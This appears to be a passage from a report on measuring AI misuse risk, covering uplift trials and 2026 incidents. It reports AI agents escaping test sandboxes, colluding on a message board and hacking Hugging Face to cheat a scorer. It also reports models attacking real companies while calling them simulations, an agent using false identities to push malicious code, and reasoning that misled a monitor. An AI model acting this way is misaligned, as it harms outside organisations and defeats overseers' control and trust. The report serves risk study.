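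Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers at least let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "moderate" may not realise their estimates differ tenfold.

### Where the multiplication misleads

Multiplying average chances is correct only if the steps are independent. Suppose one hospital in ten has a badly run network, and the gang always breaks into those hospitals and never into the others. Badly run networks are also easy to move around in, so the gang always reaches the records once it is inside. Its overall chance is then 6.5% instead of 4.5%, even though the average for each step across all hospitals is the same.

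Dependence between steps can also make a model less useful to the gang. If its exploits give the gang a 50% chance of getting in but set off alarms that halve the chance of then reaching the records, the overall chance of success is 11.3%, not 22.7%. Murray and colleagues account for this by asking experts to estimate the chance of each step assuming the previous one succeeded. These conditional probabilities are the right ones to multiply, though experts may find them harder to judge.

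Repeated attempts can change the answer even more. Suppose the gang can try to break in ten times without starting over, and each try has an independent 10% chance of success. It gets in 65% of the time, so its overall chance without AI is 29.5%. A model that raises the chance per try to 50% brings the overall chance to 45.3%. This raises the risk by about half, whereas the same help multiplied it by five for a gang with one try. A threat scenario should therefore specify how many tries the attacker gets before someone notices.

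Suppose the gang can also try to trick an employee into giving up a password, which works 20% of the time. If it tries both methods and they are independent, its chance of getting in is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28, and its overall chance is 12.7%. A model that raises the exploit's chance of working to 0.5 now roughly doubles the overall risk, to 27.2%. A model that can't write exploits but raises the password trick's chance to 0.6 increases the risk slightly more, to 29.0%, and a test limited to exploits would miss it.

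Murray and colleagues can represent such alternatives, and they distinguish an attacker who can try every method from one who must pick just one. Ackerman and colleagues also include several ways of obtaining a bacterial sample, and they call their map a "schema" because "chain" suggests a single fixed sequence.

Neither approach helps with a route that nobody has listed. In one AI Security Institute experiment, a model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data by combining five steps. Finding the attack cost less than £150. The institute's engineers could follow it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

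### Running the whole attack

Evaluators can avoid some of this arithmetic by having a model attempt the entire attack. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model's earlier mistakes and the information it finds affect its later steps, so the result already reflects how the steps depend on one another.

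In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. By mid-May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5, which finished in 3 of 10.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its attempts, and at 98.4% to finish 60%. A barely noticeable improvement on single tasks can therefore double the success rate of a long attack. The real steps are not equally hard, and ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

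When a model fails to complete a whole attack, it can be hard to tell which steps it is unable to do. AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, tests attacks on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that come before the equipment, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial controls. The newer version completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts. If evaluators started some runs partway through, they could see whether a model can do the later steps even if it fails an early one.

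"Whole" also overstates what the tests cover, because the attacker in both networks starts with access. The tests therefore skip the step that holds the hospital gang back, which is getting in. AISI's later Zero Energy network comes closer to testing that step because it has no deliberately planted way in.

Neither of the two earlier networks had active defenders, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but did not conclude that it could succeed against a well-defended one.

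### The costs, and the designers' replies

Threat-based tests use a lot of expert time. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The ransomware scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, and the researchers estimated that this would take weeks or months. To save effort, they skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, since AI could improve those only slightly. In the biological pilot, each specialist rated roughly 200 to 400 responses. Ackerman and colleagues say this takes far fewer resources than having experts play attackers.

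Secrecy makes the experts' work hard to check. Ackerman and colleagues restrict their ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) has 107 tests but publishes only two examples. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI complains that the methods and results of biological evaluations are often too opaque for outsiders to know what the evaluations measure. Epoch doubts that fear of spreading dangerous information fully explains this. It also argues that existing evaluations leave out important physical bottlenecks, and that testing these probably requires laboratory trials with people.

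Secrecy also keeps the questions out of models' training data, but it prevents outsiders from checking the most important judgement, whether the designers found the right bottleneck. Ackerman and colleagues partly solve this by publishing much of the upper levels of their map, so critics can at least look for missing steps. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a later framework for biological risks, calls their work an important step towards realistic scenarios but uses an older, more standard multiple-choice benchmark for its own comparison.

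Tests also go out of date, as the Pentagon's scenarios did. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that assessments against a threshold may be obsolete within months, which is a problem for fixed tests of either design. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had made AISI's result for that model out of date.

Test designers have tried to separate the parts of their tests that change slowly from those that change fast. Ackerman and colleagues told their specialists to list tasks that should remain necessary for at least five years, and evaluators can replace the prompts for one task without rebuilding the map. Murray and colleagues estimated in advance what higher benchmark scores would mean for risk, so evaluators can update the risk estimate when a new model appears. This stops working once a model completes every benchmark task, because a better model can't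 raise the estimate any further.

Past misuse is a biased guide to future misuse. Google's records contain the attempts its analysts noticed, and they partly reflect what earlier models could do. If few attackers used AI to discover new software flaws in 2024, that may be because AI couldn't do it, not because attackers weren't interested. Rodriguez and colleagues also considered how much each attack could benefit from AI, and they plan to keep revising their set of attacks. Murray and colleagues started from the same seven attack types but found some of them incomplete. Phishing, for example, is only one step in an attack, so they worked with cybersecurity experts to define fuller sequences.

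Developers that choose their own scenarios can also influence the result. Google DeepMind picked the attack types, surveyed Google's experts, set the 10% rule and tested a Google model. On average, exploiting a flaw took 9.8% of an attack's cost, so a slightly different rule could change how important that stage looks. Nothing suggests that the researchers chose the rule to get a particular answer, and they limited their influence by using another firm's challenges and publishing the rule. A developer under more pressure could choose a scenario whose bottleneck its model is bad at.

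Outside experts can make that harder, but they have limits. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody on their project has planned or carried out a biological attack. They argue that their specialists know the history of such weapons better than most attackers do. But attackers may be more motivated to find a route the specialists missed, so the researchers recommend using the benchmark alongside exercises in which people play the attacker.

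## What trials with people show

A randomised trial measures how much a model helps a given kind of attacker, so threat-based designers don't have to rely on experts' estimates. Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor in a threat scenario and ask them to attempt one or more of its steps. They randomly choose who gets the model and who has only existing tools. Random assignment tends to make the groups similar in skill and motivation, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the model. The result also reflects whether people can get useful help from the model and act on it, which no question set measures.

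### Plans and answers on a screen

In the early trials, people only made plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes two of these trials. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 made their biological threat plans at most slightly more accurate, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In a RAND exercise, people playing attackers produced plans that were about equally viable with or without a language model.

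Later models helped much more. The AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions compared with those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 5% of the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would imply about 20% with the model; if 50% had, about 82%. Estimating expected harm therefore requires the actual success rates as well as the ratio.

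In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Access to several leading models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers call this "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was roughly three and a half times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the experts' average of about 22%.

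Only ten of the 57 participants took the written and multiple-choice tests. These ten had no science background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 typically did one programming task each.

On one of the eight sets, a virology design problem, the novices with AI did no better (53%) than those without (58%). Everyone had received the paper the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result less reliable. If their explanation is right, AI helped mainly by finding the right source, and it would give little help to an attacker who already had it.

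Developers also run their own trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's tests with novices showed notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" in May 2025. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. A trial that small is weak evidence, but it can still justify extra safeguards, because a developer can relax them later if a better trial finds no effect.

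### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A better trial began the next month, with Claude Opus 4 among the models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report on 153 people with little laboratory experience, who had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone and received only safety training. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. They had the models' safety filters turned off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without them.

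The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between.

The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes a positive trend in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* But a lead at an early step tends to carry over to later ones, so the steps are not 22 separate pieces of evidence. In an analysis they had not planned in advance,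 the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial's results would have been hard to manipulate. The researchers registered the main outcome beforehand, and the staff who assessed samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial had ended, which would normally be a warning sign, but they didn't yet know who had been in which group. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop AI models. It had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no authority over the design.

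### Why better answers didn't become finished work

The next table shows the results on the same scale. The laboratory figures come from a standard calculation based on how many people succeeded.

| Study | Task | Odds ratio with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Writing a feasible protocol | 4.7 | 2.8–7.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solving biology problems on a computer | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |
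| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells | 1.8 | 0.9–3.5 |
| Hong and colleagues | Completing all three core laboratory tasks | 0.8 | 0.2–3.0 |

Given the internet group's success rate, if AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, about a quarter of the AI group, or 19 people, would have finished instead of four. The intervals overlap slightly, but the gains in writing protocols probably did not fully carry over to the laboratory. CSIS makes the same distinction, saying that AISI's result was about "protocol writing, not production".

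One possible reason is that text can't teach hands-on skill, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging by eye whether they are healthy. If lack of this skill were the main obstacle, novices would fail mostly at the physical steps, and models that give better written answers would help little. Consistent with this, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But growing cells was the task that experts had expected to depend on this kind of skill, and more than half of the novices working without AI managed it. It was also the task in which AI seemed to help most.

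Bad advice explains some of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the AI group's records for SecureBio and RAND, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials appeared to have requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed, so nearly all the failures seemed to have happened at the bench.

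But the participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 60 used pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose badly may also have been worse at lab work. Practical difficulties still mattered, since 17 people failed even with a workable plan.

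Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If this explanation is right, repeating the trial with current models should show more uplift, especially in tasks done largely on a computer.

Novices may also have used the models badly. If so, models working alone should outscore novices who consult them, and training should help. Zhang and colleagues found this gap on a molecular biology test, where the best model scored 49% alone and novices with AI scored 25%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong.

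Yet the people in that trial who used the models most were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model did succeed more often. Neither finding shows whether using the models more helps, because participants chose how much to use them. Struggling participants may ask more questions, but so may keen, hard-working ones. A trial could test this explanation properly by randomly giving some of the AI users much more training than the four hours that everyone received.

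Finally, the trial may have been too small to detect a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the trial was too small, a larger one with the same 2025 models would find a modest gain.

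These explanations can all be partly true. The reanalysis makes it hard to attribute the results to hands-on skill alone, and too few participants finished to claim with confidence that AI had no effect. Neither point supports the assumption that a model with an expert's test score gives a novice an expert's abilities.

### A cyber trial and its retest

RAND ran a similar trial for AISI, on hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people of varying skill attempted three complete attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants could use AI. The estimated gains from AI were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without it.

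On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. The novices gained most on the first few questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them enough basic skill or motivation to keep going, which matters if real beginners tend to give up early. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, so finishers with AI and finishers without it may have differed in skill.

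Half of the AI users met a refusal from safeguards, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. In the computer-based biology study, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This is weaker evidence than a count of refusals, because some users may have had trouble without mentioning it.

RAND published the trial on May 28, 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer models had solved all of the same challenges. The researchers used the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models in Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models carry out tasks on a computer. Each challenge took less than an hour, compared with the eight hours given to human participants, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful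 cyber knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

The retest had no novices and no comparison group, so it was a capability test. It still shows better than the trial what a beginner could do by the spring of 2026. Participants in the trial had to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out themselves, whereas an agent does nearly all the work. When a model can complete the whole task, the user's skill matters much less, so testing the model alone comes close to measuring uplift. This doesn't yet work for laboratory biology, where a person still has to handle the cells. It also has limits in cybersecurity, because the RAND challenges had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

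### Other attackers, newer models

Researchers have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous work, which makes the results harder to apply to a real attack. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, and set the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to acquire everything and make all the stages work together, so the trial probably overstates how many novices could finish. On the other hand, a determined attacker could ask a knowledgeable friend, study at home and continue past eight weeks, which the participants could not do.

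Trials also measure the average effect on volunteers, while an attack might need only one unusually able or persistent person. In the internet group, five of 76 novices completed the core tasks without any AI, so some beginners can already complete them in a well-equipped laboratory.

The laboratory trial tested only novices working alone. The highest biological thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic concern help for experts or well-resourced teams. A member of the trial team warns in a METR post (2026) that trials of such help will be much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and researchers would have to define success for work that nobody has done before. The novice trial can't show whether experts would gain less from AI because they need less help, or more because they can spot its mistakes.

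Even so, the trial's results were useful to people estimating the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after respondents saw the results and one another's estimates, though some of that agreement may have come from reading the other forecasts. Respondents also said that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, they would associate it with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Stating this beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

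The biggest practical problem is speed. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work, and the paper appeared six months after the last session.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers can run on every model. Developers would build stronger safeguards in advance so they could turn them on soon after a worrying result. METR accepts that this works only if a developer can still change the safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back if the next trial has a worrying result.

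## What incidents and recorded misuse show

In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems while evaluators were testing the models' hacking ability. People also deliberately misused public models, and developers published accounts of some cases. Both kinds of event help check threat-based and capability-based designs by showing whether anyone had tested for the ability, whether anyone had foreseen the route to harm, and which design would have given a warning.

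### Breaking in to pass a test

In July, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 software flaws, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. It had switched off the safeguards it applies to public models to measure the full ability of the models it was testing. The models worked as agents and were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet, apart from a controlled service for installing software. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had got out through a previously unknown flaw in that service and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They had inferred that it might hold the test's answers.

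Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. They could already produce the correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they got them. The attack did not improve their scores.

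The ability was unsurprising, since OpenAI was measuring it at the time and AISI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long attacks on simulated networks. But ExploitGym scores each agent separately, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Separate scores would therefore have understated what the group could do.

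Another hazard was that some ExploitGym tasks may have no solution, which the test's users had noticed and treated as a scoring problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. Epoch's adjusted maximum score is a sensible way to allow for impossible tasks when comparing models, but an agent can pass such a task only by cheating, and these agents rarely gave up.

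### A simulation connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the company found in 141,006 test runs. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident among records that the first search had missed. All four happened in hacking exercises that Irregular had built. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

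| Model | What it did | What happened when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's | It recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Its reasoning kept returning to the idea that it was in a simulation |
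| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | It stopped |

In July, Anthropic blamed the faulty setup more than the models, which seemed to believe that everything they found was part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. It also admits that it did not anticipate the incidents in its pre-release tests, which had never included a hacking exercise that mixed realistic and artificial clues and had no permitted solution.

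Anthropic has since built simulations based on the incidents, and the results depend heavily on the scenario. In one resembling Anthropic's own incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In a simplified copy of the OpenAI incident, none of the three attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A developer that had built only the second simulation would have missed the harmful behaviour Mythos 5 showed in the first. An automated tester was trying to provoke the model, so the 82% is not an estimate of how often it behaves this way in everyday use. The models' reasoning also sometimes treated the situation as fake, which was correct because it was a simulation.

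The behaviour was rare in ordinary testing. The three incidents from the July review involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including one. The behaviour was far more common in one difficult exercise for which UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions.

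In the most serious of AISI's cases, an agent created false identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way. The case suggests that the lack of a benchmark for deception, which limited the work of Murray and colleagues, is a serious gap.

Meta and Google later confirmed similar incidents. CNN covered Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

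### Warnings about the test itself

Researchers had warned that a test could itself cause harm. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) lists harm during evaluation as a hazard and notes that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread copies of itself could end with the model doing so. In August 2025, UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* warned that testing agents without adequate safeguards could put critical systems at risk. By March 2026, AISI was measuring whether models could break out of test environments (*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*). OpenAI had also designed its network controls partly to prevent unauthorised connections to the outside.

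So evaluators knew about both the ability and the route, but they were slow to act on the two together. AISI had judged the risk of giving agents internet access acceptable for earlier models, and concedes that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. At OpenAI, a team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and that agents were reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop it. OpenAI reports that the leaders who dealt with a further security problem in early July did not realise that agents were communicating with each other in this way.

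A threat-based designer could have caught the problem by treating the model as the attacker and the test network as its first target. The designer would also have needed current capability scores, since an escape that was far-fetched for a 2024 model was realistic for a 2026 one. The scores alone would not have been enough, because capability tests measure what a model can do when asked. AISI's escape tests also instructed models to escape, but in July the models escaped without being asked, to finish a different task.

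The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to be released. This threat was easy to overlook because developers test mainly to prepare for a release, so they tend to assume the danger begins then.

Some lawmakers seem to have made the same assumption. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that developers would have to report serious events only if they occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so this incident would apparently not have been reportable. The draft is dated July 13, before anyone had disclosed the break-in, so the exception could not have been written with this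 case in mind.

European officials are trying to apply the existing AI Act. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests, and some argue that a research exemption excludes them. In early December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

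### A spying campaign with little human labour

Deliberate misuse is closer to what most threat models describe. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to the Chinese state. The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI model Claude once again* reports roughly 30 attacks on companies and governments, with AI doing up to 80–90% of the work. Those percentages come from Anthropic, and outsiders can do little to check them.

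The case fits some published thinking about threats well, since Google DeepMind's cyber study and OpenAI's High cyber threshold had both highlighted AI that helps attackers work on a larger scale.

The case fits less well with studies of how much AI helps novices. A state-sponsored group presumably has skilled hackers already, so AI probably helped mainly by saving labour. If staff time is the only limit, the same team can run five times as many operations when AI does 80% of the work, and ten times as many when it does 90%. In the expected-harm formula of Murray and colleagues, this raises the number of attempts per attacker, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. A trial that compares how many novices complete one attack with and without AI would not measure this increase in attempts.

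Capability tests could also have given false reassurance by making a model seem too weak for international espionage. AISI's 16-minute estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released around the time of the campaign, is a better measure of what the model can do alone than of what a competent team can do with it, because skilled operators can divide a campaign into short tasks and step in when one fails.

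Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm. These areas include surveillance, scams and fraud, and influence operations, none of which OpenAI tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*. The omission is deliberate, given OpenAI's criteria, but it means a developer can follow its own framework carefully and still have no threshold for some of the misuse that companies keep finding.

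### Forged leaks and invented journalists

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. The centre's local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Some of the claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them.

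The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

The operators needed plausible documents and articles, and they relied on the research centre and the news outlets for credibility. OpenAI's first framework described something very different, a supremely persuasive model. A test of how persuasive a chatbot is in conversation would have revealed little about either campaign. A threat-based designer who traced the material from forger to reader would have seen that getting people to notice and trust it was a likely bottleneck. The designer could then have tested whether a model would help with that, for example whether it would invent a journalist with a believable career.

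The case gives some support to OpenAI's argument that monitoring works better than advance testing against influence operations, since OpenAI found these two by monitoring. However, OpenAI was reporting on its own monitoring and can't count the operations it missed. A campaign that got little attention online also wasn't necessarily harmless, since a forged document has had an effect if a government has to issue a denial.

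### Twice as many flaws, the same share exploited

A model's ability to find software flaws can grow much faster than the harm attackers do with them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) cites figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

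The percentage of flaws that were exploited held steady at 1.4%, but the number exploited roughly doubled along with the total. The 2025 total was below about 50,000, and 1.4% of that is at most about 700, while 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. A hospital's security staff have to deal with each exploited flaw in the software they use, even if researchers also found thousands of others that nobody attacked.

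The figures don't show that the damage doubled. Attackers may have spread a similar number of attacks over more flaws, and one widely exploited flaw can do more harm than hundreds of obscure ones. Many of the flaws were also old ones that AI had only uncovered, and fixing them makes software safer in the long run.

During 2026, models went from struggling with some exploitation benchmarks to perfect scores on at least one, yet the share of known flaws that attackers exploited stayed about the same. This suggests that attackers were limited by more than writing exploits, since they also have to find victims worth attacking and turn access into money or secrets. If AI had mostly found trivial flaws, however, the share should have fallen. The 2026 figure may still rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws recorded in October and November.

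### What goes unrecorded

Many incidents probably never come to light. By the time of its July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic took seven months to find the January incident involving Opus 4.6. A model's explanations can also hide a problem. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the model's reasoning, which described everything as a simulation. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

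Deliberate misuse is even harder to count. Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor accounts on their own services, but no developer can see how people use an open-weight model on their own computers. Attackers who want privacy have reason to choose open-weight models, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless users and those who needed the strongest models.

Developers also decide much of what outsiders learn. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the METR and Redwood researchers to focus on July 7 to 13. That period excluded the earlier incidents during training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and they say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic has promised METR broader access, including records from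 outside the period of Anthropic's own incidents.

Some of the missed warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were. Shevlane and colleagues listed harm during testing last of four hazards, and one of their examples was emotional distress to online workers. A reader in 2023 would have had little reason to expect a break-in at another company. AISI's failure is harder to excuse because its own staff had written the 2025 warning about the kind of test that went wrong.
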